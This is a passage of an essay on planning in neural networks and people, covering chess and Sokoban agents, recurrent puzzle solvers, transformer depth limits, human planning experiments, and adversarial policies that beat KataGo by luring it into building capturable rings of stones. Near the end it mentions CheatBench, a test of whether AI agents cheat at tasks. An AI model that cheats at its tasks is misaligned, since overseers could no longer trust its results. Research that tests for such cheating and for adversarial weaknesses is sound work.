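| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had evidently learned how the pieces move in a way that carries over to new arrangements, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. The agreement figures exaggerate the decline in some rows, because an opening position offers many reasonable moves and Stockfish picks only one. On the puzzles, which are a fairer test, the network did almost as well with unfamiliar sets of pieces as with familiar ones.

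The network's weakness is clearer in complete games. In ordinary chess, it ranked between levels 2 and 3 of a deliberately weakened Stockfish. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, it fell below level 1. Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, so it loses little without familiar openings. Against opponents on Lichess, the network's ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on patterns and memorised openings, and so lose strength in Chess960.

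In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last among six programs. Its input describes only the board and not Black's changed goal, so its poor result reflects both a lack of information and a failure to plan.

These tests suggest that the network has general knowledge of how pieces move, can follow forcing lines to some extent, and relies heavily on familiar positions for its strategy. The network was much weaker than the best chess transformers, which might adapt better.

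### Agents that improve when they wait

A recurrent network can run its layers again and continue its look-ahead from where it stopped. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) tested such networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

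Their main network stacks three layers, runs the stack three times before each move, and carries its internal state into the next move. The researchers trained it only by reward and gave it no search procedure or separate model of the game. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the standard test puzzles, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network.

The trained agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles when it was forced to wait for up to ten steps before its first move, even though it received no new information during the wait. A simpler recurrent network did not improve, so extra steps help only if the network has learned to use them.

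Tree search still solved more puzzles on the hardest set. A larger recurrent agent solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in ten hours. Both the network and the running time differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search, but it shows that the recurrent agent left solvable puzzles unsolved.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of agent and looked for its plans. A simple probe of its internal state could predict more than 90% of the box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the state to point a box in another direction, the agent followed the edit 49% of the time. The success rate was 82% when they only required that the box could be redirected in any of the three other directions without obviously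 getting stuck. The plan therefore helps control the agent's behaviour.

The agent also sometimes gained time to plan by walking in a circle early in a puzzle without touching a box, although every step incurred a small penalty. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it often did that instead. The agent had thus learned from the training reward to spend more computation before an irreversible move, without a rule for when to do so.

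Taufeeque and colleagues define search as producing several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent instead repeatedly improves one plan. They found no sign that it stored a value for each plan, and its need for extra time did not follow the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found plans that affected the agent's actions, but thought the process resembled a parallel search from both ends of the problem. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), partly explains the resemblance. The network stores planned pushes on a map of the puzzle. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and places negative values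 at obstacles. The weights that extend a path encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of the rules of the game.

AlphaZero's search only works forwards, while the Sokoban agent also works backwards from its targets, much as Byrnes thinks people start from the desired result when they pack a bag. So a learned recurrent process can include a part of planning that AlphaZero's designers left out.

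The agent's learned procedure also stops working beyond a certain size. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the agent to larger boards and tried it on long zigzag corridors that required no clever choices. It solved them up to a width and height of 15 squares but failed from 16 upwards, however many extra steps it took.

### Small networks that revise an answer

In 2025, two much-discussed solvers applied recurrence to puzzles written as grids. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence introduced one of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in a paper of the same name. It has 27 million weights and two recurrent parts, one of which updates more often than the other. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a feed-forward network of the same size solved none. It also scored 40% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether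 a solver can infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured HRM's score at 32% on tasks it had kept private. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), reports that the model did nearly as well when an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the two-speed design. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly improves its answer, starting from its previous state. Using the loop in training mattered more than running it many times afterwards. The model had also trained on the example pairs from the test tasks, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task.

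Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one two-layer network, which keeps a draft answer and a working state. It updates the working state six times, revises the answer once, and repeats this cycle. Using repetition in place of a larger network, a version with about five million weights solved 87% of the hard Sudoku puzzles, and one with seven million scored 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

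Ren and Liu's *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model could fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On harder puzzles, it often reached the correct answer all at once rather than gradually, or got stuck on a wrong one. Ren and Liu raised its accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55% to 97% by training it on more varied examples and combining its answers across altered versions of each puzzle and several saved versions of the network. Making several attempts gave the model a reliable way to escape a bad guess, which a single run of the loop lacked.

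### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theory explains why repetition can matter. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can, though the circuit may grow wider with the input. Their proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with input length.

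Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives a list of shuffles, each of which may rearrange all the cups. Following the ball takes one easy step per shuffle. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can be simulated by a kind of shallow circuit. Under an assumption that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, no circuit of that kind can find the ball for lists of every length, so neither can the transformer, however wide it is or however long it trains.

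A 15-layer network could still follow more than 15 shuffles by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. If each layer completed one round, 15 layers could handle 2^15, or 32,768, shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve problems of this kind if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Problems with no known shortcut are harder, such as finding the output of an arbitrary computer program after a given number of steps, where each step seems to need the result of the one before.

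Written intermediate steps remove the fixed limit, because each pass of a language model can start from a result that the previous pass wrote down. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. With one step for each item of input, a transformer can follow the cups through a list of any length. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

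Machine learning has advanced largely by doing more calculations in parallel, but some problems need a long chain of dependent steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuxi Liu, Konpat Preechakul and colleagues, argues that progress on such problems, including physical simulation and sequential decision-making, requires longer chains. It also argues that diffusion models, which produce an image or text by running a network many times to remove noise, do not gain the serial power that their number of runs suggests. That power also depends on what each run contributes to the next.

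These theorems concern inputs that grow without bound, so they don't directly limit a network playing chess on an ordinary board, which has 64 squares and a finite number of possible positions. A large enough network could in principle store the best move for each position. In practice, a network of realistic size has to calculate some of its answers, and long calculations may not fit into its layers.

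### Counting the steps

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers. A search that runs 800 simulations one after another, calling the network once in each, can perform up to 800 × 15 = 12,000 sequential layer steps before choosing a move. Many engines save time by evaluating several positions together, which reduces this depth. With batches of eight, it falls to 1,500 steps.

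| System | Layer steps before the answer | Passed from one run to the next |
|---|---:|---|
| Leela's network, one pass | 15 | Nothing |
| The same network with 800 simulations | Up to 12,000 | The search tree, with its probabilities, visit counts and values |
| Sokoban agent, first move | 9 | Its full internal state |
| Sokoban agent after six waiting steps | 63 | Its full internal state |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Up to 672 | Its draft answer and working state |

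The last figure assumes the published settings, with two layers, seven updates per cycle, three cycles per round and 16 rounds.

Each call to the network starts again from a board position, so the 12,000 steps of the search do not form one long calculation inside the network. If a middle layer finds a checkmate and the last layer discards it, the next simulation cannot retrieve it. The Sokoban agent takes far fewer steps, but each run of its network can continue an unfinished calculation.

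Search answers the objection that a single pass uses the same amount of computation on every position and cannot check its first choice. It finds the checkmate that Lin and colleagues' network undervalued and most of the sacrifices that Sandmann and colleagues' network rejected. It can also make up for the network's unfamiliarity with a position, if the rules still apply and the search can reach a clear result before it relies on the network's evaluation.

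A recurrent network can carry partial results into further computation, which answers the objection that a single pass cannot. It can also learn its own way of planning, including working backwards from a goal, without a list of legal moves. But it has no built-in way to check its answer, so it can settle on a wrong one, after which more time does not help.

A system can't learn from search or recurrence alone that the goal has changed, as it does for Black in Horde. Search and recurrence also don't guarantee a useful representation of the problem. A recurrent network could in principle develop one as it runs, but the Sokoban agents and grid solvers worked within representations they had learned in training, and AlphaZero's search works within the one its programmers supplied.

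## What people do when they think a move through

A programmer can inspect AlphaZero's search tree directly, but psychologists have to infer what a person considered from the person's move, how long they took, where they looked and what they say they were thinking.

The three views imply different behavior. If people search a tree guided by intuition, a program that does the same should predict their moves better than one that only compares the immediate options, and better players should search further or more efficiently. If practice makes search unnecessary, experts should play almost as well at a glance, and extra time should help them little. If deliberation involves more than search, people should differ from a tree search in ways that changing the tree's size cannot reproduce, for example by leaving out parts of the problem before they begin.

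### Four in a row

Chess is hard to use for this test because researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, too many to memorise, but a handful of patterns is enough to judge a position roughly.

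Their model gives a position s the value

V(s) = centre(s) + C · Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, mover) − Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, opponent) + noise

Here centre(s) measures whose pieces are closer to the middle, fᵢ counts patterns such as three in a row with the fourth square empty, and wᵢ is the weight of each pattern. C adjusts the weights for the player about to move, since that player can complete a three immediately while the opponent's three can still be blocked. To choose a move, the program works as follows:

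1. It randomly ignores some of the patterns on the board, to imitate lapses of attention.
2. It follows the line in which both players make their best moves, according to the current values, to the end of that line.
3. It adds the legal moves from there, evaluates the resulting positions, and discards moves that score much worse than the best one.
4. It carries the new value back by minimax.
5. It stops with a fixed probability, or else returns to step 2. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest value.

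Suppose Black has two candidate moves, which the program values at 2.3 and 1.8. The program examines White's replies to the first move and finds one that lowers its value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the program searches that one next. AlphaZero averages the evaluations it finds below a move, so its value for the first move would have fallen more slowly.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten parameters separately to each of 40 people, then tested it on moves they had held back. It predicted 40.8% of them, whereas a random guess with 20 squares empty would be right 5% of the time. They also compared it with 22 alternatives, including versions with a part removed, and concluded that a good model needs the pattern-based values, the tree and the lapses of attention. The tree mattered most in positions with several reasonable moves that a player can tell apart only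 by calculating far ahead. The results do not show that people use this search procedure rather than a similar one, because the researchers chose it as a simple representative of a class of such procedures.

The researchers also tested the model against data they had not used to fit it. They added a rule that ends the search once its choice is unlikely to change, and used the resulting trees to predict how long each person would take. The average correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation. In a separate eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited in its search correlated at 0.54 with the squares people looked at. Squares up to seven moves deep in the model's best line helped predict where people looked, although the nearest moves mattered most.

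The eye movements are good evidence that people consider future moves, since many of the squares they look at would be irrelevant if they were judging only the present board. But the model fails to predict more than half of all moves and most of the variation in thinking time. Some of what it fails to predict is presumably chance, and some may come from a different kind of thinking.

### What practice changes

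Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, about three and a half hours of play in all. They gained 90 Elo points on average. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that 36 points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer patterns. The players' weights for the patterns became slightly less accurate. Planning depth, defined as the length of the best line in the fitted tree, grew by about one move, even though people also played faster. The same trend appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games each. Their weights improved as well, but from a lower starting point.

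These results suggest that practice in this game made search easier rather than simply replacing it. The researchers found a possible reason when they showed people a position for ten seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. In one example, 84% of trained players correctly restored a three in a row, compared with 42% of newcomers. Someone who takes in the important patterns at once can evaluate more positions in the same time. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents recognition and look-ahead as competing explanations of expertise, but here better recognition seems to help people look further ahead.

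Deeper search did not always help. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned about 0.6 moves deeper, according to the model, but they played no better. In the model, more frequent oversights at the longest time limit cancelled out the gain from planning deeper. That explanation relies on the fitted model, and people used only a fraction of the time they had. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because its code checks every new position for a finished game.

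The model suggests that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than the players reported or earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, which inflates the figure. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths but shows the same increase in depth with practice.

Search might matter less after thousands of hours of practice than after three and a half. In 2022, Wei Ji Ma's laboratory at New York University, which also ran the human experiments, followed AlphaZero-style programs as they learned four in a row. Their planning depth grew, as people's did, but it contributed less to their playing strength late in training. We would expect this if the network gradually learns what its search finds, but people may not learn in the same way.

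The laboratory later tested its trained programs on puzzles. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) report in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero* that the eight best programs were on average 90 Elo points stronger than the best human player, which gives an expected score of 63% against that player. Yet AlphaZero failed to find the win in 45% of 92 positions where the player to move could force one within five moves. In some cases it blocked the opponent when it should have built its own threats.

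The researchers searched the network's activations for human concepts and found the concept of three in a row but not that of two in a row, the pattern from which a player builds a sequence of threats. Adding the human patterns to the network's outputs improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 13%. So a program can play better than people while lacking something they use. But the paper gives no human scores on the puzzles, so it does not establish that people would have solved more of them. It also does not show how many the program would have solved with a longer search.

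### Chess players with and without time

The oldest evidence comes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move and published the transcripts, known as protocols, in 1946. His grandmasters found better moves than strong club players, but they did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves. Players also kept returning to moves they had already examined and analyzing them further, a habit he called progressive deepening.

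AlphaZero's search returns to moves in a similar way. But a person may come back to a move with a new question after noticing why the first attempt failed, and a count of moves doesn't show this. Later studies have also weakened de Groot's finding about depth. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) cite think-aloud work suggesting that experts generally do search deeper than weaker players.

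People and programs differ enormously in how much they search. The table uses Newell and Simon's figure for grandmasters and the 2017 match speeds, assuming a full minute of search.

| Player | Positions examined for one move |
|---|---:|
| Chess grandmaster | Seldom more than 100 |
| AlphaZero, in training | 800 |
| AlphaZero, in a match | About 5 million |
| Stockfish, in the same match | About 4 billion |

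The grandmaster's figure is the least certain, because people cannot report every position they consider. Even if the true number were ten times higher, AlphaZero would still examine about 5,000 times as many. But since a few hundred simulations greatly strengthened AlphaZero, a hundred well-chosen positions could help a person a great deal.

One way to test how much thinking a move through matters is to limit the time for it. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz tournaments in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. This seems to suggest that chess skill is mostly fast recognition.

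The figure describes differences between players, though, not how much each player gains from thinking. If slow thought added exactly 400 points to everybody's strength, blitz results would predict ratings perfectly, even though any of these players would easily beat an equally gifted opponent who was not allowed to think. Blitz also leaves several seconds for most moves, enough for a little search. And if good recognition makes search more efficient, the same people will tend to be good at both. Burns himself calls search "undoubtedly important".

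Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found evidence in the other direction in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*. They compared games at different speeds on an online chess server and in world championship matches. The less time players had, the less well the difference in their skill predicted the result. If strong players relied mainly on recognition, time pressure should have hurt them less than it hurt weaker opponents and made their advantage more reliable. Van Harreveld and colleagues conclude that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. But time pressure may also cause random slips, which would have a similar effect by making any game less predictable.

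A more direct method is to compare a player's first idea with their final choice. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) did this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, using tactical chess problems with a clear best move and scoring both choices with chess software. Thinking longer significantly improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, on easy problems as well as difficult ones.

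We would expect calculation to help most with tactical problems, as the chess networks' trouble with long forced mates suggested. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, where the consequences take longer to appear. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. The benefit of deliberation that Moxley and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller in quieter positions.

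### Deciding when to think

AlphaZero's training searches were equally long whether the choice was obvious or difficult. People vary their effort, and Russek and colleagues tested how sensibly they do it in over 12 million Lichess games. For each position, they had Stockfish choose one move after looking one step ahead and another after a search to depth 15. The benefit of computation is

ΔU = U(m_deep) − U(m_shallow)

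where U is the chance of winning after each move, according to the deep search. If the shallow choice leaves a 50% chance and the deep choice a 70% chance, thinking is worth 0.2. If both searches choose the same move, it is worth nothing.

Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In games with ten minutes per player, they thought about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players.

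Players cannot know the benefit of thinking before they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. This predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players slowed down in such positions even when the deep search would have confirmed the shallow choice, as we would expect if they knew that a choice was risky but not how it would turn out.

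They also measured how much a player's winning chances fall as the clock runs down. A player who weighed this loss correctly would think longer when the benefit of thinking was larger, but by smaller and smaller increments, and average thinking times followed this pattern. Thinking times within games fit less well. The ideal player would speed up steadily as time ran out, whereas people were slowest in the middle of their allotted time. The researchers suggest that players decide on their openings in advance.

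This is consistent with tree search, since chess engines also have rules for managing their time. But people also decide whether to search at all, a decision that AlphaZero's selection rule does not make. The study measures when people think but does not identify how they decide.

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a model that learns when to plan before acting. They also had 94 people find a hidden reward in a four-by-four maze and then return to it from random starting points as often as possible in 20 seconds. The walls and the reward moved for each new round. People paused longest before their first step from a new starting point, and this pause was longer when the goal was further away.

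The model is a recurrent network with 100 units. At each moment it can either take a step, which uses 400 milliseconds, or imagine a sequence of up to eight steps, which uses 120 milliseconds. It picks the imagined moves from its own policy and predicts where each one would lead. Those moves, and whether they reached the goal, then become part of its next input. This input changes the network's internal state but not its weights, and can make the network more likely to take the imagined route if the sequence succeeded and less likely if it failed.

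Jensen and colleagues let the network imagine sequences but gave it no rule for when to do so. After training on eight million rounds, it imagined a sequence on about 30% of occasions, mostly in the situations where people also took longer. The network looks ahead without a search tree, visit counts or a fixed procedure for comparing branches. It simulates one possible future at a time, and its internal state carries forward what it learns. In this respect it resembles the Sokoban agents that walked in circles to gain time, except that those agents had to develop their own way of looking ahead.

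Cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, sometimes fire in rapid sequences that correspond to paths through a familiar place. Jensen and colleagues found that these "replays" in rats closely resembled their network's imagined sequences. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that people showed more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. Both findings suggest that brains simulate sequences of future steps, but they do not establish whether the brain arranges those sequences in a tree.

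### Planning over a simplified problem

The models discussed so far plan with the whole board or maze. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* describes a jet-lagged visitor to London who has a map of the underground and wants to reach Buckingham Palace. A tree search would consider stations and the routes from them. Researchers have proposed ways to make this search smaller, such as discarding unpromising branches, limiting the depth or falling back on a familiar strategy. These all leave the map as it is, but the visitor could instead ignore most of it.

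In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this, in a *Nature* paper called *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Participants moved a dot through mazes containing several separate obstacles. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each one. The researchers' model chooses a simplified maze c, containing only some of the obstacles, by maximising

value(c) = U(plan made with c) − cost(c)

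U measures how well the plan works in the real maze, and the effort required rises with the number of obstacles in c. A person can safely save effort by leaving out an obstacle in a far corner, but if they leave out one that blocks the chosen route, the plan runs into a wall.

People were more aware of the obstacles that the model included, and remembered them better. The pattern remained in a version of the experiment where the obstacles vanished as soon as the participant began to move, so that people had to plan in advance. They had apparently chosen which parts of the maze to plan with, instead of planning with all of it and cutting the search short.

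The maze experiments are the clearest experimental support in this area for the view that deliberation involves more than a search through given positions and moves, but they cover only a mild change of representation. Someone who leaves an obstacle out of their mental picture of a maze is selecting from a description the experimenter supplied, whereas solving the mutilated chessboard by thinking of colours requires adding something to the description.

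Kaplan and Simon's reply about the chessboard applies here too, since choosing among simplifications is another search. People who ran that search in their heads would do more work than if they planned once through the full maze, because calculating U for every simplified maze requires planning a route through each. They must have some easier way to guess what matters. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* examines visual attention as a possible source of that guess, and a trained network could in principle supply one too. AlphaZero's network, however, guides which moves the search tries and cannot remove a piece from the board it searches.

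### From board games to other decisions

People evidently look ahead when a task rewards it, guided by a rough sense of value, and they still do so after practice. But researchers choose these tasks because they reward looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues wanted a game in which strong play requires thinking several steps ahead, so a search model's success there is weak evidence about how often people deliberate that way elsewhere. They say their model applies only to two-player games with no element of chance. They also expect skill in chess and Go to depend more on learning what to look for, since the important features of those games are less obvious.

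Their paper lists career decisions alongside board games as examples of planning. No experiment here tests the connection between the two, and Ma told Medical Xpress (2023) that it is "crucial" to connect laboratory planning with real-life planning.

Even in the laboratory, people do some of their thinking before the first move. Jensen and colleagues' network needed millions of rounds to learn how the maze task worked, whereas people could do it immediately after reading the instructions. Before the timing began, they had turned a few sentences into a model of the maze that they could plan with.

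## Errors that further search does not correct

Tree search found most of the sacrifices that Leela's chess network rejected, because trying a move soon revealed its consequences. But in some positions, a strong program keeps choosing a losing move after millions of simulations, while an amateur can work out the right one. The best-studied case is in Go.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all of its liberties. A cyclic group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring's owner has to save it before the opponent captures it, usually by capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties.

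In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, which, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. When KataGo played without search, an early adversary beat it by getting it to pass too soon. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, and the next adversary learned to make KataGo build a ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

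The adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public Go server and lost to one of the researchers, also a novice. Yet it won most of its games against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, even when KataGo used far more search than it needs to beat any human.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
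| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Ten million simulations also take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so even this partial protection is impractical for most users.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won the same way without a computer's help. He places a group for KataGo to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and secures the capture before KataGo defends. In one game against KataGo with 100,000 simulations per move, he had the inner stones in place by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS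 server, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would hardly ever lose to anyone.

### What the network gets wrong

David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesizes that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Its layers pass information from stone to stone, and on a ring this information can go all the way round without any sign that it has returned to its starting point. A ring with four liberties might then register as having eight or twelve, and look safe. But ordinary code already supplies KataGo with some liberty counts, so the error may be in predicting the group's future safety rather than in counting its current liberties.

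Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They changed the colour of one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. The two positions also produced clearly different activations in a few channels of layer 26, and additional training on rings changed the same channels.

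KataGo typically and mistakenly estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of a game. It often lowered that estimate only one move before its group was captured, when it could no longer save the group.

### Why more simulations help so little

Averaging does not remove an error that a whole family of positions shares. Suppose the network's value for each position in the tree is

estimate = true value + 0.4 + noise

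where 0.4 is a bias common to every position with the ring still on the board, and the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging n estimates divides the noise by √n and leaves the bias alone. The typical total error is the square root of bias² + noise².

| Estimates averaged | Bias | Noise | Typical total error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.401 |
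| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.400 |

The bias changes the ranking of moves because it raises the values only of those that leave the ring in danger, rather than raising all values equally. Suppose a move that saves the ring is worth 0.3, and the network judges it correctly. A move elsewhere is worth 0, but its average settles at 0.4, so the program plays it. More simulations make that average more precise without bringing it closer to 0.

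The bias disappears in any line searched as far as the capture, because the ring is no longer on the board. If a fraction f of the simulations get that far, the average for the bad move is 0.4 × (1 − f), which falls below 0.3 once f exceeds a quarter. Minimax would need only one such line to reject the bad move, provided the opponent's moves in it were sound. But few simulations reach the capture, because the biased values make the opponent's attacking moves look useless and the selection rule rarely picks them.

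Extra simulations help only if they take the search deeper, and searching deeper takes many more simulations. With ten plausible moves at each turn, there are a million lines of six moves and 100 million lines of eight. In the games that Wang and colleagues' adversary won, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when it used a weaker search, and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million simulations. The adversary had apparently learned to set up the capture further ahead, where it was harder to find.

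More search does help in practice. In ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in five with 50,000 simulations and in eight with 500,000. But in five harder positions, from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion simulations.

Further search does help against a different weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes an adversary trained to get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, after which a rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but its success fell sharply above 1,024. The damage from this mistake always follows within a few moves, whereas a ring can be lost almost any number of moves before its capture.

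Go programs sometimes misjudge ladders, one of the first tactics beginners learn, even with thousands of simulations. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture, the other has a single escape each time, and the pattern continues diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. Ladders show that depth can cause errors even when there are very few choices at each move. KataGo's programmers solved the problem by writing ordinary code that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network.

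### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, many of which he had prepared by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games when KataGo used 1,600 simulations per move. But after further training against the updated network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, again by capturing rings.

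Tseng and colleagues tested a later version of this repair and two others. For one, they alternately trained a KataGo network and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The table gives results for new adversaries against defenders using 65,536 simulations per move. The last column compares all the computation behind each adversary with the defender's.

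| Defence | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training, relative to the defender's |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on prepared rings | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

All three adversaries captured rings. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network built larger, oblong rings, and the one from the ninth round left only a small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can save any of the rings by capturing the stones inside. The defender from the ninth round had nearly always beaten the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it had learned to handle the rings it met in training but not the next variation.

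The transformer's loss makes it unlikely that convolutional layers alone are the cause. But the transformer was the weakest of the three defenders, roughly as strong as a top human professional, and had far less training than the adversary that beat it. A much deeper transformer might do better, although this one lost to rings even on 13-by-13 boards, where there is less to connect.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer blocks reduced the average probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, but it leaves other adversarial strategies to future work. The other repairs also seemed to work until someone trained an adversary specifically to beat them.

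As of 2026, it is not known whether a new adversary could beat the latest KataGo networks. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at tasks, uses a KataGo network with the same design as those that lost to adversaries in 2023 and 2024, but it does not test ring-shaped groups of stones. It checks its Go answers with repeated engine searches and warns that this does not prove there is only one winning move. The warning is sensible because repeating a search will not reveal an error that the search makes every time.

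### Fortresses in chess

A fortress in chess is a defensive arrangement that an opponent with more material cannot break. For example, suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on dark squares and a pawn on the a-file, and Black has only a king, which has reached the corner a8. White is four points ahead by the usual count, with three for the bishop and one for the pawn. But a8 is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it and White cannot drive the king away. The game is therefore a draw, and the reason is the colour of a square, as it is in the mutilated chessboard problem.

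A bounded search can easily miss a fortress. The program has to score the position where the search stops, and *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish long did this with hand-written rules about the pieces and the stage of the game. In a fortress, the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of every line, so every line gets a high score, and no capture or checkmate shows that the score is wrong. The stronger side can also put off repeating a position by making another harmless move. The rules force a draw only after each player has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, a total of 100 turns. Searching that far with even two choices per turn would mean about 10^30 lines, though a program that recognises repeated positions would have far fewer to examine.

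Replacing hand-written rules with a neural network does not correct these errors if the network learns from the rules' scores. The network that Stockfish adopted in version 12 learned to predict the score that the engine's hand-written rules would give after a moderate search, so it would tend to inherit any error that such a search leaves in place.

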